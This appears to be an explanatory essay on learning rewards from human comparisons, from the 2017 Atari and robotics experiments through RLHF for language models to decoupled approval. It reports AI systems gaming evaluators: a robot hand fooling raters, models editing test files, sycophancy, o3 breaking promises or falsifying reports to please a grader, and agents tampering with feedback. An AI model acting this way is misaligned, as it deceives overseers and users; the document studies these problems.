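The 2017 algorithm trains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model. The reward model, written r̂(o, a), predicts the reward for taking action a after observation o. In Atari games, it uses the last four frames. Three processes run at the same time without waiting for one another to finish.

In one process, the agent acts, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase its predicted reward. The Atari agents used an actor-critic algorithm, so they had the kind of learned critic that COACH replaces with a person.

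Another process cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person. The person can choose the left or right clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". The program stores every answer except "can't tell". People took three to five seconds to judge an average pair.

The remaining process trains the reward model on the stored answers. The updated model then supplies the agent's rewards, the agent's behaviour changes, and the next clips show the new behaviour.

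Because people judge a recording with a fixed beginning and end, the program doesn't need the correction for reaction time that TAMER uses. A single comparison still doesn't show which moment in a clip decided the choice, so the reward model has to infer this from many comparisons.

Questions come fastest at the start. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy, and the rate then fell in proportion to

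2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

where T is the number of frames so far, so it had halved after two million frames. In Atari, the program trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers, to give enough weight to new behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues also removed clues about the goal from the tasks. They blacked out the Atari scores. Some robotics tasks normally end when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling matters, so they replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. They hid the loss of lives and the end of each game from the Atari agents, which turned every game into one endless run, as Knox and Stone had done with their maze.

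### From choices to rewards

To train the reward model, the program needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total predicted rewards of the two clips, each the sum of r̂(o, a) over every step of the clip. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Chess ratings work similarly. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

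If the clips have totals of 3 and 2, the prediction is

e³ / (e³ + e²) = 20.09 / (20.09 + 7.39) ≈ 0.73

so the model expects people to choose the first clip 73 per cent of the time. But people sometimes press the wrong key or stop paying attention, however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the prediction to

0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71

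Training makes the reward model's predictions fit the recorded answers by reducing the loss

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ log P(2 ≻ 1)]

where the sum covers all the stored comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose clip 2, the values are reversed, and for a tie both are ½. With a prediction of 0.71, the loss is about 0.35 if the person chooses clip 1, 0.79 for a tie and 1.23 if they choose clip 2. Surprising answers therefore change the model most.

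The allowance for random answers limits this effect. If the totals differ by 10 and someone picks the worse clip by accident, the loss is 10 without the allowance and about 3 with it.

Only the difference between the totals affects the prediction. Totals of 103 and 102 also give 73 per cent, so comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether an ordinary moment is worth 0 or 100. The program sets this baseline arbitrarily by shifting the predicted rewards so that they average zero. In a task that never ends, this shift doesn't change the best plan.

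Comparisons also avoid the excess praise that had kept far-sighted agents from finishing the maze. A person comparing two clips can't praise both, except by calling a tie, which ranks neither above the other.

The formula assumes that people judge a clip by adding up the value of what happens in it, regardless of when it happens. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that the program could instead give later events less weight. Other researchers later tested whether people's choices follow such a sum.

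### Choosing which clips to show

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, whose outputs it puts on the same scale and averages. The program trains each network on a different random sample of the comparisons and holds back about 37 per cent of the data from each to check whether the network is just memorising answers.

To choose which pairs of clips to show the person, the program draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and has each network predict which clip the person will prefer. It then shows the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If three networks give clip 1 a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance of being preferred, the person's answer will show that at least one of them was badly wrong. The answer is likely to be less informative when all three predict 70 per cent.

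Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation, since the networks may disagree about something that hardly matters for the task. On some tasks the rule did worse than picking pairs at random. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found no improvement over random choice and dropped the rule. Wilson and colleagues' large gain on Mountain Car did not carry over to these bigger tasks, at least with this method of choosing pairs.

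### Results on robots and Atari games

The researchers compared agents trained on human choices with agents trained on synthetic labels, which a program produced by always picking the clip that earned more of the task's real reward. They also trained ordinary reinforcement-learning agents on the real reward.

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
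| Discount factor γ | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Runs behind each synthetic-label curve | 5 | 3 |
| Runs behind each human-label curve | 1 | 1 |

The robotics tasks included balancing a pendulum, reaching for a target and making robots of various shapes walk, hop or swim. On all eight tasks, agents trained with 700 synthetic labels nearly matched those trained on the real reward, although their training was less stable. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. Contractors who didn't know how the algorithm worked gave most of the feedback, but one of the authors gave it for the Reacher and Cheetah tasks.

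With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the real reward. One explanation is that the reward model also learns to reward behaviour that usually comes just before success, which gives the agent earlier hints. In the version published at NIPS, Christiano and colleagues added that the cause might instead be differences in reward scale or exploration settings.

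On the Ant task, where a four-legged robot must run to the right, human labels clearly outperformed synthetic ones. The researchers had told the contractors to check first whether the robot was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. The task's own reward function included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus worked less well. The result therefore depends on the instructions as well as on the contractors' judgement.

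The Atari games were harder. With synthetic labels, the agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, and eventually on Seaquest and Qbert. They improved at Space Invaders and Breakout but never matched it. The contractors played each game for five minutes before judging it. On most games, their labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels.

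In Qbert, where the player jumps between blocks to change their colour, the agent trained on human labels never cleared the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected this was because short clips of the game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg also listed Breakout as a failure in DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Learning through human feedback* (2017).

In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human preferences did much better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's score. The player scores by overtaking cars, which an agent that starts with random moves rarely manages, so ordinary reinforcement learning had little to learn from. The contractors, however, preferred clips in which the agent made any progress towards overtaking. The agent trained on their choices still did only about as well as DQN, another standard algorithm, trained on the score.

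Human labels probably did better in Enduro more because that algorithm was weak than because human feedback is generally stronger. Ibarz and colleagues repeated the approach on nine Atari games with a version of DQN, and their Enduro agents outplayed people even with synthetic labels. When they added demonstrations by an expert player, human labels beat synthetic ones only in BeamRider and were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Their annotators tended to prefer clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the resulting reward models sometimes led the agent to keep repeating behaviour that achieved nothing.

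The human-label results are also uncertain because each curve comes from a single run, and reinforcement-learning agents can perform very differently from one run to the next. One contractor's irregular schedule visibly affected the Hopper curve. The overall pattern across 15 tasks is fairly good evidence that the method works with real people, but a difference on one task, such as Ant or Enduro, is much weaker evidence. A reproduction with public code, *learning from human preferences*, trained agents to play Pong from synthetic preferences and to keep level with other cars in Enduro from human preferences, but it doesn't verify the individual curves.

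### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The method is more useful for tasks that have no reward function than for benchmarks, where an existing one lets researchers measure progress. To test it without a reward function, the authors taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat the movement after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

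According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot built up about 70 hours of simulated experience in the meantime. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip.

Two other behaviours took similar effort. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars instead of overtaking them from about 1,300, although changes in the background scenery disrupted this. The authors gave all of this feedback themselves, and the evidence is a set of videos. The videos show that a person who knows the method can teach a new behaviour quickly, but they don't show how well a newcomer would do.

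The method saved human time by showing people only a small fraction of the agent's training. In Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 time steps, about half of one per cent of a run of 50 million. At 15 steps a second, the full run would take more than 900 hours to watch. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36, or five hours at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels much further would save little, since computing already cost nearly as much.

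### What happened without each part

Christiano and colleagues next ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method at a time. The ablations used synthetic labels, so they tested the algorithm rather than the human evaluators.

One ablation replaced comparisons with scores, training the reward model to predict a clip's exact total reward instead of which of two clips was better. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because rewards varied so widely in size that exact totals were hard to predict. In Atari, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither approach was consistently better. They had chosen comparisons mainly because people found it easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

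Another experiment replaced clips with single frames on the robotics tasks, and the agents did much worse with the same number of labels. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Raters needed a moment to understand what they were seeing, so clips shorter than a second or two saved them hardly any time.

The most serious failure came from collecting all the labels at the start. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

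The early clips showed an agent that could barely play and probably lost far more points than it won. A reward model trained on those clips could learn that missing the ball is bad without learning much about winning. Once the agent could return every shot, it faced situations the labels had never covered, and nobody was comparing rallies with winning shots. Leike and colleagues explained that the model may overestimate the reward in such situations, which leads the agent to seek them out.

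The rallies resemble the loops in Knox and Stone's maze, but in the maze the excess praise came from the trainers. The Pong labels were accurate because they came directly from the game's real reward, and the model was wrong about behaviour it had no labels for.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. When the agent finds a loophole in the reward model, the behaviour appears in new clips, people rate it poorly, and the reward model changes. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing reward models from successful runs and using them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents' predicted reward rose sharply while their real scores collapsed. The frozen models had learned from thousands of comparisons spread over a whole run, so even a large and varied set of labels did not prevent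 this. Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary episodes of this kind when feedback continued during training.

### The hand in front of the camera

Continuing feedback helps only if people can see what is wrong. OpenAI's 2017 announcement described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object. This looked like a successful grasp to the people judging the clips, so they preferred it.

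In this case the reward model may have predicted people's choices perfectly. But the people chose wrongly because a flat image gave them too little information about depth. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake, unlike in Pong, where they would have corrected the error there. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so the evaluators could judge depth.

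OpenAI described such policies as tricking the evaluators, but the robot didn't need any idea of what a person believes. Trial and error could have put the hand in front of the object by chance, and once people preferred the resulting clips, training would make that position more common. The announcement gives this as an example without reporting how often it happened or how many people it fooled, and grasping is not among the eight robotics tasks in the paper.

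Akrour and colleagues had come close to predicting the difficulty in 2014. They planned to test whether a small humanoid robot without touch sensors could learn to grasp a soft plastic glass from its camera and a user's feedback, and they expected the task to be hard for the user too.

Ten years after that, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed the problem mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human judgements, usually through a reward model. They defined two ways training can go wrong when evaluators see only part of what happens. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes its performance look better than it is, as the robot hand did. In overjustification, it puts excessive effort into making a good impression. They proved that under some conditions RLHF is certain to produce at least one of the two.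 They also found that if the designers know what the evaluators can't see and allow for it, the feedback sometimes contains enough information to recover what people want, but in other realistic cases it does not.

Christiano and colleagues had tried to avoid such problems in the main experiments. They removed the standard robotics tasks' penalties for large torques, the turning forces at the joints, because people can't see torque in a video. That makes the benchmark fairer, but a designer who cares about wear on a real robot can't leave those penalties out.

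### Adding up predicted approval

OpenAI's videos of the Atari agents included a bar showing the model's prediction of how much a person would approve of the current behaviour. TAMER and Christiano's Arthur take the action with the highest predicted approval, whereas the 2017 agent treats each prediction as a reward and is trained to maximise the total over time.

Suppose a Pong agent hits the ball and wins the point two seconds (30 time steps) later. If the reward model gives 1 for the winning moment and 0 for everything before it, the shot's discounted return with γ = 0.99 is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, so the agent has an incentive to hit the ball well. A myopic agent using the same reward model would get 0 however it hit the ball, so it would have no incentive to choose one shot over another.

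The instructions to the contractors divided the work in the same way. Contractors were to choose the clip in which better things happened and to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". In Atari, they were also told to ignore how the agent got into its situation. A TAMER trainer or Christiano's Hugh, by contrast, is supposed to consider where an action will lead. The 2017 contractors could leave most of that to the algorithm, although those judging Enduro did look ahead when they rewarded progress towards overtaking.

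This allowed the agents to learn long sequences of behaviour from people who saw less than two seconds at a time. It also meant that nobody had to approve a whole plan. An overseer would probably give a poor rating to the decision to keep a Pong rally going for ever, but the agent could learn to do so if the reward model scored the individual moments well. An approval-directed agent could also make mistakes if it learned from too few examples, since it too depends on a prediction of what people would say.

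A shorter horizon would not have prevented the false grasp. If the overseer judges through the same camera, moving the hand in front of the object may earn the highest rating even when the agent considers only its next action. Hugh might judge more accurately than a contractor who spends a few seconds on each pair of clips, because he could take hours and ask for a second camera angle. But the agent would then have to predict his better-informed judgement, and the 2017 raters never supplied examples of such judgements.

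## What human comparisons measure, and the move to language models

The 2017 method assumes that people compare two clips by adding up the value of what happens in each, but the contractors who rewarded progress towards overtaking in Enduro already seemed to judge differently.

Knox and Stone, who had designed TAMER, returned to the question with colleagues in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022). They proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour in it falls short of the best available.

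### Reward sums and regret

The regret of a single action is

regret(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

where the star marks values for an agent that acts as well as possible from then on. The best action in a state has a regret of 0, and every worse action has a positive regret. The regret of a clip is the total over its steps. If chance plays no part in the task, the values in the middle of the clip cancel out, which leaves

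regret = V\*(start) − [sum of rewards + V\*(end)]

Someone who judges by regret therefore considers where the clip starts and ends as well as the rewards in between. The formula that turns scores into choices is the same as in 2017, except that the clip with the lower regret is more likely to be chosen.

Regret is a kind of advantage with the sign flipped. COACH's advantage compares an action with what the agent currently does, whereas regret compares it with the best possible action and so stays the same as the agent improves.

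Suppose a van loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for each coin it picks up and gains 50 when it reaches its destination, which ends the task. It starts five moves away, so the most it can score is 50 − 5 = 45. In clip A, it drives two moves towards the destination. In clip B, it drives two moves away from it and picks up a coin on each move.

| Clip | Sum of rewards | Value of the end position | Regret |
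|---|---|---|---|
| A: towards the destination | −2 | 50 − 3 = 47 | 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0 |
| B: away, with two coins | 0 | 50 − 7 = 43 | 45 − (0 + 43) = 2 |

Under the 2017 formula, without its allowance for random answers, someone who adds up rewards has an 88 per cent chance of choosing clip B, while someone who judges by regret has the same chance of choosing clip A, because two coins don't make up for a detour of four moves.

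Knox and colleagues give the example of one car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape reduces the second car's reward, while the first car has not yet received any penalty, so the car that is about to crash has the higher reward sum.

The two accounts also differ when luck matters. Buying a winning lottery ticket produces a high reward sum but was probably a poor decision. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and the question they are asked.

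### The delivery experiment

To find out which account fits real choices, Knox and colleagues taught people on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. It resembled the example above but added roadblocks, rougher roads, and sheep. Hitting a sheep lost the player 50 points and ended the task. Participants learned what everything was worth in dollars, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

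They measured how well each account fitted people's choices by its average loss, the quantity that the 2017 method reduces during training. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, reward sums gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50, 54 and 57 per cent for the choices people actually made. Regret fits better, but neither account predicts individual choices well.

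Even when the difference in reward sums was constant, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more (p < 0.0001). The choice of account also affected the driving policies a program learned from the comparisons. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, regret led to near-optimal driving more often than reward sums did, and with about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected part of the data solely to help the reward-sum method. Without that data, the method did worse than driving at random.

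Regret also has a theoretical benefit. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best policies, whereas comparisons based on reward sums can fail to do so. Suppose the penalty of 1 point per move became a bonus of 1 point. The best policy would then be to avoid the destination forever. But the reward sums of equally long clips would all rise by the same amount, so people who judge by reward sums would make the same choices as before. A program could not learn from any number of these comparisons which of the two tasks it was doing.

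The experiment used one map with no randomness, and participants knew exactly how many points everything was worth. Raters in most other projects have no such scoring system and may also be worse at recognising the best available action.

### Changing how people answer

If people don't judge clips the way an algorithm assumes, its designers can change the algorithm or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They used the delivery game again and compared people who received some form of guidance with people who did not.

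| What the researchers did | People per group | Shift towards reward sums | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's reward sum or regret | 39–43 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Taught this in one game and tested it in another | 10 | p < 0.01 | None |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | p < 0.05 | Not significant |

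The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" In other versions, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage people to judge by the sum of rewards, or which path reflected better decision-making, to encourage them to judge by regret.

Training in regret did not carry over to the new game, perhaps because the calculation was tiring, and there was also less room for improvement. In that game, regret fitted the choices of people given no guidance better than reward sums fitted the choices of people trained to use them. This supports the 2022 result with new participants.

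In a version with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, each group of 10 people answered one of three questions. One question was meant to make people consider where the van ended up, but it moved their answers significantly towards regret, which suggests that wording affects answers in ways that can be hard to predict.

The p-values probably overstate the evidence because the tests treat every comparison as independent, although each person made up to 50 comparisons and a group often had only nine or ten people.

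The 2017 contractors also had guidance of this kind. They were told to judge only what they saw in the clip, which probably moved their answers towards reward sums, so the delivery experiment may not describe their choices well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which people knew their answers would train a system and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it what they thought it should learn.

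### Treating an advantage as a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) showed that if people judge by regret but the program assumes they are adding up rewards, the reward model learns an estimate of the optimal advantage, which is regret with its sign reversed.

If the estimate is perfect, the mistake does little harm. The best action in each state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so no policy can total more than 0. Maximizing the sum of future scores therefore gives the same best policies as taking the highest-scoring action at each step, whatever the discount factor. In tests, Q-learning learned faster from these scores than from the task's real reward, because each score already reflects an action's long-term effects.

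Estimates have errors, and comparisons between equally long clips can't determine whether all the scores are too high or too low. In the van game without coins, a move towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a move away has an advantage of −2. If the learned scores are all 1.5 too high, these moves score 1.5 and −0.5.

| | Move towards | Move away | There and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| True advantage | 0 | −2 | −2 |
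| Learned score | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |

An agent that adds up the learned scores with γ = 1 can earn 1 point per round trip forever, so it never finishes. This is the same kind of positive cycle as in the frog's maze, but it can arise even if nobody gives too much praise. A greedy agent compares +1.5 with −0.5 and drives to the destination. If the scores are too low, every loop may lose points, and an agent that adds them up will then end the task even when it should keep going.

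Knox and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. The agents performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent would do better based on whether the task should end and whether the most rewarding loop gained or lost points. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

One remedy is to extend some training clips past the end of the task, when there is nothing more to gain or lose. This brought the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way there. The 2017 team had avoided much of the problem by hiding or removing the ends of tasks.

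Choosing the highest-scoring action in each state is right if people judge by regret and the learned scores rank the actions correctly. The agent is then following TAMER's rule, with scores learned from comparisons instead of button presses. If people add up rewards instead, the learned scores are rewards, and a van that acts greedily turns round to collect the coins. Choosing actions to maximize the sum of the scores can work reasonably well in either case, which may be why the 2017 method succeeded even if its assumption about people was wrong.

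### From clips to whole answers

Researchers at OpenAI, again including Christiano, soon applied the 2017 approach to text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had people choose the best of four continuations of a passage. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model and then GPT-2, an early language model. The reward for an answer y to a prompt x was

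R = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and ρ is the original model. The second term is a penalty for making an answer much more likely than it was originally. With β = 0.1, for example, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23. This helps to keep the text coherent and close to the kind of writing that people had judged.

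After a model was trained on 5,000 comparisons to write vividly descriptive continuations, people preferred its continuations to those of the original model 86 per cent of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied a similar procedure to summaries of Reddit posts, with people choosing the better of two.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to a wide range of requests. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked answers from the model. People preferred answers from one of the resulting InstructGPT models, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks that called for using only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of answers, compared with 41 per cent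 for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the training reflected the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not of people in general.

The Atari clips contained many actions, but in the language projects people judged a whole answer, which counts as a single action. With only one action, there are no later rewards to discount, so the comparisons give no information about what γ should be. Chat systems of this period were also trained to maximize the score of each answer, without counting what happened later in the conversation. In effect, they used γ = 0 between turns, as TAMER does between actions.

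Knox and colleagues argue that this is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because later turns in a conversation also matter. It makes sense if the score is an advantage. For example, a rater might prefer a clarifying question to a confident guess because it will lead to a better answer on the next turn. That rater has already looked ahead, as a TAMER trainer is supposed to.

The resemblance to TAMER is only partial, because the rater judges an answer as one step while the algorithm treats it as a long sequence. A language model has too many possible answers to score each one, so reinforcement learning trains it to choose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reward model scores the answer only after the last token, and Ziegler and colleagues used γ = 1 so that this score would count in full for every earlier token.

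### Long tasks with automated graders

By 2025 and 2026, companies were also training models as agents that read files, run programs and change code before anyone judges the result. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the trade newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes a trend towards models that can work alone for longer. For coding tasks, automated tests of the finished program often replace the human rater.

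This brings back the long horizon of the Atari experiments. Many earlier actions are rewarded or punished based on a test result at the end, whether or not anyone approved of each one. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models by rewarding solutions that passed the tests, without checking how the models had reached them. Both learned to change the test files instead of solving the tasks.

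Human comparisons of long interactions have come into use more slowly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues knew of no training method in wide use that compared whole multi-turn conversations. If such comparisons become common, it will matter much more whether people judge by the sum of rewards or by regret, since the two accounts can give the same result for single answers.

### Models that please their graders

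Ziegler and colleagues saw an early case of a model learning a weakness in its raters' judgement. After training on 60,000 comparisons, their summarising models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some raters apparently treated copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Raters even preferred the copied summaries to ones written by people. When choosing among four summaries, the researchers agreed with the hired raters only 46 per cent of the time, but with each other about 60 per cent of the time.

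A model can also win approval through sycophancy, flattering people or agreeing with them when it should correct them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that praised users excessively and endorsed their wrong answers. The Nuanced Perspective's *Reinforcement Learning 101* attributes this to a training process that could not distinguish being agreeable from being helpful. This is plausible, but one faulty update can't show how much of the behaviour came from human ratings.

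Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it was doing so, then released it as a test for methods of detecting hidden objectives. Their work shows that a model can behave this way, but not that ordinary training produces such a model.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model aims to help or to get a good grade, because a good grader rewards helpful behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where these aims lead to different behaviour. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

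They changed these beliefs by training copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. For a second copy, they reversed the preferences. If G is the grader, D the other party, f a style and ¬f its opposite, the measure is

grader gap = rate of f when G wants f and D wants ¬f, minus rate of f when G wants ¬f and D wants f

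A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the other party. Reversing both preferences matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users share it. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognised such statements as a test.

They applied the method to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 model, with no safety training. At each stage, they trained 36 copies, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gaps in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear in two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed in the other two.

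Another test, on honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool it needed to finish a coding task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
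|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern. The late model's honesty under a grader that rewarded honesty is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave under a different grader.

Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on Redwood's two models. In a test of one coding style, the average grader gap rose from 33 percentage points before Redwood's training to 86 after it in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other. The researchers also trained three models, each to please a known party, and the measure mostly identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

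The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, lists several limitations. The tasks were mostly short, and the trend comes from a single training run. Both sets of documents also made the early model break its promise less often than before, perhaps as a side effect of drawing attention to honesty. This makes the absolute percentages less reliable than the growing difference between the two conditions.

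Højmark and colleagues also review signs of the same tendency in newer models. When monitoring Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. METR, an evaluation organisation, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Both findings are weaker evidence of reward-seeking than a change in behaviour when the grader's preferences change.

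Varied training may be one cause of reward-seeking. A habit such as editing test files works only in some tasks, while working out what the grader will reward can help in nearly all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simple mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it is rare at the start.

Arthur, the agent in Christiano's proposal, would also follow its grader's wishes over anyone else's, but its grader is Hugh, the person it is supposed to serve. In the o3 experiment, the grader was separate from the developers the model was supposed to serve. When the two wanted different things, the model from late in training often followed the grader.

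## Decoupled approval: a 2020 test of tampering with feedback

The o3 experiment measured whether a model does what its grader rewards. A model with access to the grading process can also change the grade instead of doing the task. A short horizon does not rule this out, as Christiano's commenter pointed out in 2014. In 2020, Jonathan Uesato, Ramana Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a remedy called decoupled approval and tested it on neural networks in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*.

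Uesato and colleagues group TAMER with approval-directed agents because both act myopically on judgements that already account for future consequences. They also include COACH, Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar's corrective algorithm, which fits less well.

### Feedback that the agent can change

A companion paper, *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. The assistant might get the user hooked on games, because the user's preferences would then be easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings would go up. Standard reinforcement learning theory can't describe this problem because it assumes that the agent always receives the true reward.

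Kumar and colleagues therefore defined corrupt-feedback decision problems, which separate the reward from the feedback. The true reward r(s, a) measures how well the agent does the task, but the agent never sees it. Instead, the agent sends the overseer a query k in state s. The overseer's true answer is δ(s, k), and the agent receives

d = c(s′, k, δ(s, k))

where s′ is the state after the agent's next action and c is the corruption function. If nothing has interfered with the feedback, c leaves the answer unchanged. For the assistant, the true reward is the user's satisfaction according to the preferences they had before any manipulation. The corruption function covers the gap between those preferences and the ratings they actually enter.

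With approval feedback, the query is an action, and δ(s, a₁) is greater than δ(s, a₂) whenever the overseer prefers a₁ to a₂, so the ratings only have to rank the actions correctly. Value advice is more demanding, because the adviser has to state the return an action would lead to if the agent acted optimally afterwards. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Reinforcement learning with value advice*, trained agents on three Atari games with value advice from a search program.

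### Asking about a different action

A TAMER agent gets feedback only on what it has just done, so an action that corrupts the feedback also corrupts its own rating. The overseer could rate every proposed action before the agent carries it out, but the agent would then have to wait for the overseer at every step.

Decoupled approval removes the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks for approval of the other, k. It then learns only from the answer:

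θ ← θ + α d ∇π(s, k) / π(s, k)

This is MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH update, with the queried action in place of the one the agent carried out.

Suppose a robot can either tidy a room or lean on the device that records its ratings. The overseer thinks tidying deserves +2 and leaning deserves −3, but leaning adds 10 to whatever the device records.

| Action the overseer rates | Recorded while the robot tidies | Recorded while it leans | Average if both are equally likely |
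|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| Leaning | −3 | 7 | 2 |

In ordinary approval learning, the robot always asks about the action it is carrying out. It gets 2 for tidying and 7 for leaning, so it learns to lean. In decoupled approval, it gets feedback on all four combinations of the action carried out and the action asked about. The averages are 7 for tidying and 2 for leaning, which is the right order. If the robot leans with probability p, the averages are 2 + 10p and −3 + 10p, so tidying is always 5 points ahead.

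If the robot has a softmax policy and starts with equal scores for the two actions, ordinary approval learning lowers the score for tidying by an average of 1.25α per step. Decoupled approval raises it by an average of 1.25α, the same amount as if leaning had no effect on the device.

### Why the tampering cancels out

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount, c, to every rating, whichever action the agent asks about. Write g(k) for ∇π(s, k) / π(s, k). The amount c depends on the action the agent carried out, while g(k) depends on the action it asked about. Since the agent drew the two independently, the average update (leaving out α) splits into two parts:

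E[(δ(s, k) + c) g(k)] = E[δ(s, k) g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)]

As in the derivation of COACH, the average of g(k) is zero, so the second part disappears, leaving the update the agent would have made with uncorrupted feedback. In ordinary approval learning, a and k are the same action, so the average doesn't split this way and the agent learns to favour actions that raise c.

This guarantee applies only on average. A single rating in the robot example can still be 10 points too high, which makes learning noisier. With neural networks, there is also no general proof that the agent ends up with the best policy.

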